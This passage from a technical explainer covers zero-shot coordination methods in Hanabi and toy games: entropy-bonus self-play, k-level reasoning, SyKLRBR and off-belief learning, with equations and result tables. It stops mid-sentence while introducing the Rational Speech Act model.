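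Two designers would not have to agree on the exact coefficient, because agents trained with different coefficients cooperated almost perfectly if both values were high and close together. Networks that saw only the latest observation needed a much larger bonus. Forkel and colleagues suggest that such networks depend on very specialised conventions because they can't remember earlier hints.

The result also depends on a PPO setting called $\lambda$. PPO judges an action by comparing what happened after it with the predictions of a critic, a network that estimates future rewards. A higher $\lambda$ makes PPO rely more on actual rewards and less on the critic. With the coefficient at 0.05, the cross-play score was 16.18 at $\lambda = 0.8$ and 24.48 at $\lambda = 0.9$. At $\lambda = 1$, both self-play and cross-play scores fell to 14.96. The failures at lower settings may occur because a critic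 that happens to overrate one of two equivalent actions can push the agent towards it.

Four runs are too few to measure the low-bonus scores reliably. Forkel and colleagues list a second set of two-player runs with a coefficient of 0.01 and the same $\lambda$ of 0.9, which averaged 22.78 in cross-play, compared with 15.45 for the first set. The high-bonus scores varied far less.

In the original Overcooked, cross-play also approached self-play as the bonus grew, and in some kitchens cross-play was still improving at a coefficient of 0.5. Earlier studies of the game had used at most 0.1, and sometimes as little as 0.005. In Yokai, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to cooperate effectively.

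### When a high bonus gives a poor policy

Agents that always reach the same policy may still reach a bad one. Forkel and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of the cat-and-dog game in which either player can also end the game for 1 point. If Alice must give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, a coefficient slightly above 8 produces the best symmetric policy. Alice shows Bob the animal, he earns 10 points for naming it, and they finish with 7.

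If showing the animal loses 8 points, the best symmetric policy is still to show it, for a net score of 2. But with a coefficient of 8, Bob names the animal correctly only 71% of the time in training, even when he can see it. His turn is then worth about 6.8 points on average, less than the 8 points lost by showing the animal, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point. Making Bob reliable after training doesn't change what she has learned. She would learn to show the animal only if the coefficient were below about 4, and at that level the agents still invent a code for the light.

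An even simpler example has three actions. Two players earn 3 points if both choose the first or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing if they differ. Strangers should choose the third. But when the partner acts almost at random, each of the first two actions is worth about 1 point and the third only about 0.67. Above the threshold, the players learn to prefer the first two equally. After training, they average 1.5 points instead of the 2 they would get by both choosing the third.

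The lever game that motivated Other-Play has the same structure. With a nearly random partner, an ordinary lever yields about 0.1 points on average and the odd one 0.09, so a high bonus leads agents to choose at random among the nine ordinary levers. Strangers would then average 0.11 points instead of the 0.9 they would get by both choosing the odd lever. In the repeated game with two identical levers, a high bonus removes the conflict between repeating and switching, but only because the agents pull levers at random throughout, so they average 1 point instead of 1.25.

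### What this means for earlier verdicts on self-play

These results weaken the general claim that self-play produces agents that fail with strangers. Muglich and colleagues measured a cross-play score of 4.02 for independent PPO in two-player Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues reached 24.45 with the same basic algorithm, which is higher even than the 21.64 that Muglich and colleagues obtained with learned relabellings. The implementations differ in other ways, but when a specialised method beats plain self-play, part of its advantage may come from a badly chosen entropy coefficient in the self-play baseline.

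Researchers usually choose such settings by their self-play scores, which reveal almost nothing of the problem. In two-player Hanabi, the low bonus even scored slightly better in self-play. Forkel and colleagues recommend also measuring cross-play and trying a much wider range of coefficients. Designers can measure cross-play on their own by pairing agents from separate runs.

The finding that SAD agents do poorly in cross-play still holds, since SAD chooses actions by their Q-values and has no entropy bonus. Success between separate runs also doesn't guarantee success with other partners. Chirra and colleagues found that the high-bonus agents averaged 24.43 with one another but only 11.64 with human-proxy bots, which imitate recorded human games.

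## K-level reasoning and a best response to all levels

K-level reasoning starts with an agent that acts at random, so its actions can't carry a private code. A second agent learns to play well with the random one, a third learns to play well with the second, and so on. This method doesn't need a list of symmetries either. Hu and colleagues tried it in Hanabi in 2020 with poor results. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results, partly from training all the levels at the same time.

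### Steps of reasoning in a guessing game

K-level reasoning comes from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to choose a number from 0 to 100. In some groups, the person closest to two thirds of the average won the prize. The average can't exceed 100, so two thirds of it can't exceed about 67. If nobody chooses a number above 67, the target can't exceed about 44, and so on. Players who follow this reasoning to the end, and expect everyone else to do the same, choose 0.

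Nobody in these groups chose 0 in the first round, and the average was about 37. Nagel attributed this to people reasoning for only a few steps. Someone who chooses at random will pick 50 on average. A player who expects this from the others should choose two thirds of 50, or about 33, and a player who expects the others to choose 33 should choose 22. Almost half the choices were close to 33 or 22, and at most one in ten reflected three steps or more. The best choice would have been about 25, so a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

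In general, a level-k player gives the best response to a level-(k−1) player:

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_{k-1}),$$

where level 0 is usually random. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, trace the model to Nagel, to Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, and to their own earlier work with Bruno Broseta. They report that most people in such experiments take one to three steps.

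Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant in which a player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. If $f(h)$ is the share of people who take $h$ steps, a k-step player expects to meet them with probability

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}, \qquad f(h) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^h}{h!}.$$

$\tau$ is the average number of steps, and a value of about 1.5 fitted people's choices in many games. With this $\tau$, a two-step player in the guessing game expects 40% of the others to choose at random and 60% to take one step. Their numbers would average 40, so the player chooses about 27 instead of 22.

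### Why the ladder starts with a random player

A random player gives a red hint equally often whether or not the partner's second card is playable. The partner therefore learns only which cards are red from the hint, not why the player gave it. A level-1 agent can learn to use only this grounded information.

This is only approximately true in Hanabi, because Cui and colleagues' random agent chooses only among legal moves. A hand with fewer colours and ranks allows fewer hints, which makes each possible hint slightly more likely. But this small effect follows from the rules, so it is the same in every training run.

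The higher levels build on this literal reading. A level-1 agent plays a card when the hints and the stacks show that it is probably safe. A level-2 agent has a partner that acts on facts, so it can learn to provide useful ones. A level-3 agent has a partner that gives useful hints, so it can start to treat a hint about a card as evidence that the card is worth playing. By this level, the agents rely on more than grounded information, but ideally their conventions have developed from literal hints rather than accidents in training.

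Economists choose level 0 to suit the game. Crawford and colleagues describe models of games with private information in which a level-0 player's choice doesn't depend on what that player knows. A random hint is uninformative for the same reason. For games where players can send any message, economists often assume that level-0 players tell the truth and believe what they hear. Hanabi doesn't need this assumption, because its rules require hints to be true.

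Cui and colleagues give another reason to expect separate runs to agree. In principle, each level determines the next, so two designers who both start from a random agent at level 0 should end up with compatible policies, even if they share nothing else.

### When level 0 doesn't settle the matter

The lever game shows a gap in this argument. Against a random partner, an ordinary lever averages 0.10 points and the odd one 0.09, so level 1 pulls one of the nine ordinary levers, which are all equally good. Random variation in training determines which one. If level 1 pulls lever 4, level 2 does best by pulling lever 4 too, and so does every level above it. In another run, level 1 and every level above it may pull lever 7. Agents paired across runs then average 0.11 points, the same as self-play agents.

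Breaking ties at random, as Camerer and colleagues' model does, would remove the dependence on accidents. Level 0 would then fully determine the higher levels, but each of them would pull one of the nine ordinary levers at random, and strangers would still average 0.11. The argument works only if each level has a single best action or its tied actions are compatible with each other.

If level 0 slightly favoured the first lever, players at every higher level would pull that lever, which would solve the problem. Crawford and colleagues describe models of this kind for games in which some labels stand out, but designers in zero-shot coordination have no shared labels. Crawford and colleagues also discuss evidence that people sometimes use "team reasoning", which means following the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. Two players who reasoned this way without shared labels would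 pull the odd lever, as Other-Play agents do. K-level players don't find the odd lever because none of them considers what would happen if both players reasoned in the same way.

Ties can also lead higher levels to adopt arbitrary conventions. In the three-action game described earlier, where C always earns 1 point, A and B each earn an average of $(2 - 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3$ of a point against a random partner. Level 1 therefore chooses C, which is the best choice for strangers. But against a partner that always chooses C, all three actions earn 1 point, so level 2 may arbitrarily choose A, and every later level will then choose A too. In another run, they might all choose B.

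A cognitive hierarchy avoids this. A level-2 player still expects to meet some random players, which makes C strictly better than A or B, and the same is true at every higher level. But random players don't help in the lever game, because they make the odd lever look worse than the others.

The policy at a given level may also get no training in some situations. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues tested a cognitive hierarchy on a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice can end the game for 1 point and Bob can end it for half a point. Level 1 learned to end the game, because a Bob who acts at random can't use anything Alice shows him. The higher levels immediately adopted private codes for the light, so pairs from different runs earned 10 points or lost 10. They never learned that Alice could give up 5 points to show Bob the animal.

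A strict k-level ladder can produce such codes because a level-1 Alice always ends the game, so the level-2 Bob who trains with her never gets a turn. Nothing in his training determines what he would do if he saw the light. If he happens to guess "cat" when it is on and "dog" when it is off, the level-3 Alice can use that code to earn 10 points. In another run, Bob may guess the other way round. Hu and colleagues' agents trained with a mixture of levels, so their codes may have arisen differently.

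### The first attempts in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues hoped that k-level reasoning and cognitive hierarchies would discourage arbitrary symmetry breaking, since both models had predicted human choices well in other games. They trained ten levels of k-level reasoning and five levels of a cognitive hierarchy, with three random seeds for each model. They trained the levels one at a time. A team with a random partner soon loses all three lives and would normally lose all its points too, so Hu and colleagues let the team keep its points during training.

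Neither method worked. In the k-level ladder, cross-play scores alternated between high and low from level 5 to level 10: 6.14, 2.08, 6.28, 1.82, 6.87 and 2.05. Self-play scores alternated too, and the highest was 10.26. In the hierarchy, cross-play never rose above 2.5 points, while self-play reached 7.22 at level 5, so its agents were learning to cooperate with themselves much faster than with each other. The five levels took several days to train, while SAD and Other-Play agents needed less than 20 hours to reach 23 points in self-play.

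Hu and colleagues don't explain why the odd levels of the ladder did better than the even ones. The three-action game shows how this can happen. If players break ties at random, level 1 chooses C. Level 2 then finds all three actions equally good and chooses at random, so level 3, like level 1, has a random partner and chooses C, and the pattern repeats. Camerer and colleagues found a similar cycle in a game where players decide whether to enter a market with limited room. When each level responded only to the one just below, successive levels followed opposite rules. Something similar may have happened in Hanabi, where an agent gets little practice at interpreting hints if its partner doesn't give good ones.

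In hindsight, Hu and colleagues were not surprised by the failure, because both methods were bound to fail in the lever game. But the lever game shows only that k-level reasoning can fail when several actions are equally good. In Hanabi, the literal content of hints breaks many of these ties. If a partner takes hints literally, then in every training run a hint that helps identify a playable card is worth more than one that doesn't.

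### Training all the levels at once

Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment with five levels, a newer training system and five random seeds. Their agents learned by independent Q-learning. They first trained the levels one after another, with 24 hours for each. They then trained all five together for 24 hours, using a central server to exchange policies:

1. The server stores a randomly initialised network for each level above 0.
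2. A separate machine trains each level. It fetches its own network and that of the level below.
3. The machine plays many games between the two and adjusts only its own network, towards a best response.
4. After every 50 adjustments, it sends its network to the server and fetches the latest version of its partner.

Each level gets as much training as before, but training all the levels takes one day instead of five. The main difference for the learner is that its partner keeps changing. Level 3 starts to learn from a level-2 agent that knows almost nothing, and the two improve together.

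Cui and colleagues measured how well each level played with agents of the same level from other runs, with the level below from its own run, and with the level below from other runs:

| Level | In sequence: cross-play | In sequence: own lower level | In sequence: unseen lower level | Together: cross-play | Together: own lower level | Together: unseen lower level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.82 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 4.55 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
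| 2 | 10.08 | 6.66 | 7.15 | 15.67 | 9.95 | 9.81 |
| 3 | 13.10 | 17.99 | 12.62 | 20.67 | 19.27 | 18.85 |
| 4 | 14.18 | 21.41 | 15.48 | 21.05 | 22.61 | 22.45 |
| 5 | 17.17 | 22.77 | 17.04 | 22.14 | 23.47 | 23.16 |

Training the levels together instead of one after another raised the level-5 cross-play score from 17.17 to 22.14, and the results varied much less between runs. But even sequential training scored 11 points more than Hu and colleagues' level-5 agents had in 2020. Both studies used the same basic method, so slower or less effective training probably caused much of the earlier failure. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which change mattered most.

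A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores usually suggests that agents haven't formed private codes, but it is weaker evidence here because a level-5 agent never trains with a copy of itself. In the sequential ladder, level-5 agents scored 16.97 in self-play and 17.17 in cross-play, yet they had formed private codes with the level-4 agents from their own run. They scored 22.77 with those partners and only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. When the levels were trained together, this difference was only 0.3 points.

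Level 3 is the first level at which the sequential agents' scores fall with unseen partners. One likely cause is that level 2 has several equally good ways to inform a partner who takes hints literally. For example, to identify a playable red 3, it could name the colour first or the rank first, and different runs may settle on different orders. A level 3 agent can then learn that a colour hint from its own partner usually indicates a playable card, and misread a partner that starts with ranks.

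### Why a changing partner helps

Cui and colleagues suggest that a changing partner exposes the learner to more kinds of situations, which prepares it for unfamiliar partners. They suggest that the partner's changes also make its actions less informative, so the learner has to rely more on grounded information.

At the start of training, all the networks give every action nearly the same value, so they would act almost at random under a rule that turns values into probabilities. They become more predictable as they learn. The mixture of all a partner's past versions is more random than those versions are on average, because two versions can act differently in the same situation even if each one always acts the same way there.

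Suppose that half the versions of a partner say "red" exactly when the learner's second card is playable, and the other half say it exactly when the fifth card is playable. Each card has a 10% chance of being playable, independently of the other. Leaving aside the literal meaning of the hint, the probability that the second card is playable after "red" is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55.$$

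If the learner's partners were only the first half of the versions, playing the second card would always succeed. With a 55% chance of success, it would fail almost half the time, so the learner has much less reason to adopt either code. A high entropy bonus has a similar effect because it keeps the partner noisy during training.

However, the learner doesn't give every past version of its partner equal weight. It trains on a store of at most 131,072 recorded games, and new games replace old ones. By the end, it may be training mostly with versions of a partner that has nearly stopped changing. Cui and colleagues' explanation only holds if what the agent learned early still affects how it plays. This is plausible because an agent that already reads hints literally, and whose partner expects this, may gain little by switching to a private code.

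Games in which agents lost all three lives give the clearest evidence that sequential agents are less robust. Level-5 agents lost this way in 0.4% of games with their own level-4 partners, whether they were trained sequentially or together. With level-4 agents from other runs, the rate rose to 19.8% for sequential agents and 0.6% for agents trained together. A lost game scores zero, so the extra losses account for about 4.4 of the 5.7 points that the sequential agents dropped. The 19.8% has a reported error of ±18 percentage points, so some pairings must have failed far more often than others.

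Cui and colleagues also looked at the values agents gave to their possible actions just before losing their last life. In over 90% of cases, the agent gave a positive value to the fatal play and negative values to hinting and discarding, which were safe. The negative values for the safe moves suggest that the agent was in a situation its training hadn't prepared it for. The high value for the fatal play is less informative, because an agent always takes the action it rates highest.

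Cui and colleagues tested whether changing partners are harder to read by training networks to predict hidden cards from the actions of level-1 agents. One set of networks saw only the finished agent, and the other saw ten versions from different points in its training. The prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, was 1.58 for the finished agent and 1.70 for the mixture. The mixture was harder to predict, as expected, and the difference is well outside the reported error of 0.01. But Cui and colleagues report this measurement only for level 1, while the table suggests that the damaging codes form between levels 2 and 3.

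### A best response to all levels

Cui and colleagues improved the results further by training one more agent alongside the ladder, as a best response to all its levels. They call the method synchronous k-level reasoning with a best response, or SyKLRBR. The agents in the ladder serve only as training partners, and the extra agent plays with unfamiliar partners.

With five levels above the random one, the share of training games played with level $j$ is approximately

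$$w_j = \frac{e^{-1}}{(5-j)!}.$$

Levels 5 and 4 each account for about 37% of the games, level 3 for 18%, level 2 for 6%, level 1 for just over 1%, and the random agent for less than 1%. The agent therefore practises mainly with the most capable partners, but also with some weaker ones.

The cross-play and self-play scores in two-player Hanabi were:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
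| K-level, trained in sequence (level 5) | 16.97 | 17.17 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, trained together (level 5) | 21.65 | 21.42 |
| K-level, trained together (level 5) | 22.29 | 22.14 |
| SyKLRBR | 23.40 | 23.29 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 |

SyKLRBR beat Other-Play in cross-play without using the colour symmetries, though its self-play score was lower. Off-belief learning scored slightly higher still in cross-play, at 23.76. Self-play with a high entropy bonus has since reached 24.45 with a much simpler procedure.

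The extra agent doesn't know its partner's level, but the partner stays at one level throughout a game and the agent's network has a memory. Its best policy is therefore to look for clues to the level in the partner's moves and adjust its play, which a level-5 agent has little reason to learn. Suppose the partner gives a hint that a level-2 agent would give 40% of the time in that situation and a level-5 agent only 2% of the time. Before the hint, level 5 was six times as likely as level 2. Afterwards, level 2 is about three times as likely as level 5, so the agent should be more cautious about reading hidden meanings into later hints.

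Cui and colleagues think this ability to adapt within a game explains part of the improvement, but they don't test it directly, for instance by checking whether the agent treats the same hint differently after a partner has played badly. The improvement might have a simpler cause. The extra agent trains above level 5, so it is partly a sixth level. Cross-play rose by 1.1 points from level 4 to level 5, and SyKLRBR added another 1.15. A plain level-6 agent would have been a useful comparison, but they report only five levels.

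### How it differs from a cognitive hierarchy

Both SyKLRBR and a cognitive hierarchy train an agent with a mixture of levels. In a hierarchy, every agent from level 2 up learns from a mixture, whereas in SyKLRBR only the extra agent does, and each agent in the ladder learns from a single level. SyKLRBR also gives more weight to higher levels, while in Cui and colleagues' hierarchy, about three quarters of the level-5 agents' partners came from levels 1 and 2.

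Cui and colleagues give two reasons for the hierarchy's lower score. Its agents spend most of their training with weak partners, so they don't learn much from the stronger ones. Hints from a mixture of weak agents are also less reliable, so the learner has less reason to use them. Cui and colleagues compare the hierarchy's performance to that of level 3 in the k-level ladder, but its cross-play score of 21.42 is closer to level 4's.

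The experiment doesn't show whether the hierarchy's structure or its weights made the difference. Cui and colleagues took the weights from research on people, which aims to describe players who mostly take one or two steps of reasoning. A designer who wants a strong partner has no reason to copy that distribution. A hierarchy whose agents trained mainly with the levels just below them might have done as well as SyKLRBR, but they don't report one.

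### What the ladder still leaves open

Two designers who use this method have to agree on level 0, but they probably don't need to agree on the exact number of levels. A level-5 agent scored 23.16 with level-4 agents from other runs, more than the 22.14 it scored with other level-5 agents. These scores also suggest a weakness, which Cui and colleagues acknowledge. Each level trains with the one below and then partners the one above, so it may face situations it hasn't practised. Even when the levels train together, a level-5 agent scores 1.3 points less with level-5 agents it hasn't trained with than with its training partner.

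Cui and colleagues also concede that their agents can still be brittle with unfamiliar kinds of partners. All their results come from two-player Hanabi, and the agents in each cross-play test differed only in random seed. They suggest searching for a better way than a ladder to decide which agents learn from which.

A random level 0 also has a drawback. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues point out that a level-1 agent expects its partner to keep acting at random for the rest of the game. This keeps the agent from reading hidden meanings into earlier moves, but it also gives the agent no reason to share information, because a random partner won't use it. A level-2 agent has a partner that uses information, but it no longer learns from purely random actions. Even when both players see everything and take turns, a hierarchy generally needs as many levels as the game has moves to find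 the best policy.

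## Off-belief learning: separating past actions from future ones

A level-1 agent in k-level reasoning has no reason to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to keep acting at random. Hu and colleagues remove this drawback in *Off-Belief Learning*. An off-belief agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy, usually a random one, had chosen them, but it expects everyone to play well from now on.

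Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) illustrates the effect with a card game. Alice draws a red or blue card that Bob can't see, and they win 5 dollars if he guesses its colour. Alice can send him "1" or "2" for free, or pay 1 dollar to show him the card. In self-play the numbers come to stand for colours, but which number means which colour varies from run to run. An off-belief Bob treats each number as if Alice had picked it at random, so after a number he guesses right half the time and they win 2.50 dollars on average. If he sees the card he is always right and they make 4 dollars after the fee, so Alice learns to show it.

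### The counterfactual value

Let $\tau$ be the full history of a game, including the hidden cards, and let $h^i$ be the part that player $i$ has seen. If everyone had followed a policy $\pi_0$ so far, Bayes' rule would give the player a belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid h^i)$ about the full history. Let $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ be the reward the team can expect from that point on if everyone follows $\pi_1$. The counterfactual value puts the two together:

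$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\cdot \mid h^i)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\big].$$

It is counterfactual because the players have not really been following $\pi_0$. The value of a single action $a$ has the same form,

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid h^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\cdot \mid h^i)}\big[R(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big],$$

where $s$ is the current state and $\tau'$ is the history after the action. The new policy favours actions with high values:

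$$\pi_1(a \mid h^i) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid h^i)/T\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a' \mid h^i)/T\big)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls the randomness, and when it is small the player almost always takes the best action. Future players also follow $\pi_1$, so they will read earlier moves as if they came from $\pi_0$. Alice can therefore expect Bob to act on a hint, but only on what it literally states.

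### Why there is only one answer

Hu and colleagues prove that for any $\pi_0$ and any $T$ above zero, exactly one policy $\pi_1$ satisfies these equations. The proof requires a game of limited length in which players take turns, and it works backwards from the last move. On that move, the player's belief depends only on $\pi_0$ and there is no future to consider, so each action has one definite value and the formula gives one set of probabilities. On the move before, the player's belief again depends only on $\pi_0$, and the reply to each action is now known, so these values are definite too. The same argument applies to each earlier move, back to the first.

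In self-play this calculation is circular. Bob's best response to a red hint depends on when Alice gives it, and when she should give it depends on how Bob will respond. Any code that both players follow is a consistent solution. Off-belief learning removes this circularity because Bob's reading of the hint no longer depends on Alice's actual policy.

Two designers who choose the same $\pi_0$ and $T$ should therefore end up with the same policy, and their agents should score as well together as each does in self-play. Neither designer needs a list of symmetries. If $\pi_0$ treats all colours alike, so does $\pi_1$, because a unique solution can't favour one colour, as with the high entropy bonus. The argument also applies to conventions that Other-Play can't remove, such as using any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The designers can agree on a uniformly random $\pi_0$ without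 sharing names for the actions.

Games with simultaneous moves need an extra step. If two players must choose the same lever out of two at the same time, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest letting one player move first and hiding the move until the other has chosen. The second player then assumes that the first acted according to $\pi_0$. Who moves first can affect the result, so the designers would have to agree on the order as well.

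The unique policy that off-belief learning produces can be a poor one. In the lever game, the second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so the odd lever looks worse than the others, as it does to a level-1 agent. At a low temperature, the second player therefore chooses evenly among the nine ordinary levers. The first player expects this and does the same, so they average 0.11 points instead of the 0.9 they would get by both pulling the odd lever. Further levels don't help, because each one starts from players who avoid the odd lever.

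The theorem also requires $T$ to be above zero so that equally good actions get equal probabilities. Otherwise training noise would determine which of the nine levers each run settled on, as it does in the k-level ladder. In Hanabi, however, Hu and colleagues train agents to take the highest-rated action, so their agents only approximate the ideal the theorem describes.

### Improvement from level to level

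Designers can repeat the procedure, using the level-1 policy as the new $\pi_0$ to get level 2, and so on. Hu and colleagues prove that self-play scores can't fall from one level to the next, apart from a small loss caused by the temperature. If a game lasts at most $t_{\max}$ moves and offers $|A|$ actions, then

$$J(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_0) - t_{\max}\,T\log|A|.$$

To see why, take a team that follows $\pi_0$ throughout and switch it to $\pi_1$ one move at a time, starting with the last. At each switch, the team really has followed $\pi_0$ up to that point, so its beliefs are correct. Choosing the action with the highest value can't lower the score. Under the formula, the team sometimes picks a worse action, which lowers the score by at most $T\log|A|$ per move.

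Hu and colleagues give a smaller loss of $T/e$ per move, or about $0.37T$, but this is wrong when there are three or more actions. If one action is better than two others by $1.5T$, the average loss is $0.46T$. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, since the loss still vanishes as $T$ approaches zero.

If the policies eventually stop changing from level to level, the final one is close to an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain more than a small amount by deviating at any point. A single level need not be an equilibrium, because its players ignore what they could learn from how their partners actually behave.

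### Optimal grounded play

Suppose $\pi_0$ chooses its actions without regard to private information. The probability of each past action is then the same for every possible deal, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and leaves the grounded belief

$$\mathcal{B}_G(\tau \mid h^i) = \frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tau')}.$$

$P(\tau)$ is the chance of the deal, and the other factors rule out deals that don't fit what the player has observed. In Hanabi, this leaves the literal content of hints and the cards in view as the player's evidence about the deal.

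Hu and colleagues prove that level 1 then approaches an optimal grounded policy as $T$ goes to zero. Such a policy is the best way to play for people who draw no conclusions from their partners' choices and know that nobody else does either. The details of $\pi_0$ don't matter, so a player who hints 80% of the time regardless of the cards leads to the same level 1 as a uniformly random one. In a cognitive hierarchy, however, changing the random player's habits can change the best response, because those habits also affect the rest of the game.

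The cat-and-dog game shows how this works. In the version where Alice can end the game for 1 point and Bob for half a point, working backwards gives:

| Alice's action | What Bob believes | Bob's best reply | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the light | Cat or dog, equally likely | End the game | 0.5 |
| End the game | – | – | 1 |
| Show the animal | Knows the animal | Name it | 10 − 5 = 5 |

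If Bob guessed after seeing the light, he would average 0 points, so he ends the game instead, and Alice does best by showing him the animal. Hu and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. The level-1 off-belief agents earned 5 points with every partner, while pairs of self-play agents earned 10 or lost 10 depending on whether their codes matched.

Off-belief learning should also succeed in Forkel and colleagues' version, where showing Bob the animal costs 8 points and a high entropy bonus leads Alice to end the game instead. At a low temperature, Alice can count on Bob to answer correctly, so she shows him the animal and they earn 2 points.

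In theory, higher levels should play the original game the same way as level 1, since a level-1 Alice has no reason to switch the light on more often for cats than for dogs. In practice, Hu and colleagues' runs began to diverge at higher levels. They explain that some situations come up so rarely that training noise grows from one level to the next. If Bob's estimate of the probability that "on" means "cat" drifts from 50% to just over 52.5%, guessing "cat" becomes better than ending the game for half a point. Alice can then earn 10 points by switching the light on for a cat, and at the next level the noise has turned into a convention. Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularisation as a remedy.

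### The training procedure

In a very small game, a program can calculate every belief, then work backward from the last move to calculate every value. For larger games, the most direct approach is to have the players follow $\pi_0$ up to some move and $\pi_1$ from then on, training $\pi_1$ only at the move where they switch. The beliefs are then correct automatically. But if $\pi_0$ is random, Hanabi players soon lose all their lives, so they would rarely reach the positions that matter to a good team.

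Hu and colleagues instead let the agents play with their current policy and imagine what the hidden cards would be if $\pi_0$ had been playing:

1. They record many games played by $\pi_0$ and train a belief network on them. From one player's history, the network predicts that player's hand card by card, from the oldest to the newest.
2. The agents play real games with the current version of $\pi_1$.
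3. On each turn, the belief network draws a possible hand for the player about to move. Replacing the player's real hand with this one gives an imagined state.
4. The player chooses an action, and the software carries it out in both the real state and the imagined one.
5. In the imagined state, the partner replies according to the current $\pi_1$.
6. The learner moves its estimate for the action towards the imagined rewards from these two moves plus the best estimated value at the player's next turn.
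7. The real game continues, and the next player goes through the same steps.

If $r'$ stands for an imagined reward and $h'$ for an imagined history, the training error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \Big[r'_t + r'_{t+1} + \max_a \hat{Q}(a \mid h'_{t+2}) - Q(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]^2,$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is a slightly older copy of the network, which keeps training stable.

Suppose a private code starts to form, so that Alice says "red" mostly when Bob's red card is playable. In the imagined states, that card is a random red card that fits what Bob can see. Playing it fails in many of those states, so Bob gains nothing by learning the code. But if Alice's hint tells Bob the last thing he needs to know to play a card, he plays it in the imagined reply, and the reward raises the value of her hint.

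The partner has to respond to an imagined hand, not the one it has been seeing during the game. Hu and colleagues therefore feed only public information into the network's memory, since this information is the same in the real and imagined games. The method also requires a simulator that can continue a game from any imagined state.

### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained four levels, with five runs for two players and ten for three. The three-player cross-play scores come from teams in which every player is from a different run. For comparison, the table includes Other-Play agents:

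| Method | 2 players: self-play | 2 players: cross-play | 3 players: self-play | 3 players: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 20.52 | 20.41 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 22.71 | 22.50 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 23.19 | 22.85 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 23.98 | 17.36 |

The first row shows that a Hanabi team can average almost 21 points without any conventions. Level 2 adds about 2.4 points in two-player cross-play, but the gain from level 3 to level 4 is only about one standard error. The advantage over Other-Play is larger with three players, where Other-Play agents score more than 6 points lower when they play with independently trained partners.

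In theory, self-play and cross-play scores are equal at every level. With two players, the gap is 0.07 points at level 1 but grows to 0.34 at level 4, as one would expect if training errors accumulate from level to level. Better training can shrink the gap. Forkel and colleagues' version reached 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play at level 6.

To check whether level 1 plays without conventions, Hu and colleagues looked at what players knew about each card they played. Players knew both the colour and the rank more than 60% of the time, a much higher share than for any other agent tested, and only the rank roughly 28% of the time. When Hu and colleagues inspected the rank-only plays, they found that the cards were safe to play whatever their colour, like a 1 at the start of the game.

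Level-1 agents also sometimes play a card they know nothing about. They give so many hints that they often run short of hint tokens, so late in the game they may risk a spare life on a new card. They stop when they have one life left. This is compatible with grounded play because the decision depends only on the odds.

### How conventions appear

The higher levels do use conventions, which develop from the order in which level-1 agents give hints. A level-1 agent usually has to reveal both a card's colour and its rank to get the card played. It tends to start with whichever hint makes it more likely, given only public information, that the partner has a playable card.

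For example, suppose Bob holds a red 3 and the red stack has reached 2. If the other stacks are empty, and we ignore the cards in the players' hands, 2 of the 8 remaining red cards are playable, as are 2 of the 10 remaining 3s. Bob would see a 25% chance that his card is playable if Alice named its colour and a 20% chance if she named its rank, so she would start with "red". If the blue and green stacks have also reached 2, then 6 of the 10 remaining 3s are playable, so she would start with "3".

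A level-2 agent takes this habit into account. If it is told "red" in the second position, it can infer that the card probably isn't the red 3, since a level-1 partner would have said "3". It can also infer that a partner who passes up a move that looks good has probably seen a reason not to make it.

K-level agents also build on the habits of the level below, but separate runs may develop different habits. In off-belief learning, the order of hints follows from the deck and the stacks, so separate runs should agree on it. At higher levels, agents play fewer cards that they know completely and infer more from their partner's choices. By level 4, they rely about equally on colour and rank, whereas the Other-Play agents mostly relied on one or the other.

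### The parallel with language

Hu and colleagues compare their ladder to the Rational Speech Act model, which describes how people understand more than a sentence literally states. In its basic form, as Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out, there are three steps. A literal listener $L_0$ rules out everything that would make the utterance $u$ false. A speaker $S_1$ chooses words that would lead this listener to the true state $s$. A pragmatic listener $L_1$ then works out what such a speaker probably meant:

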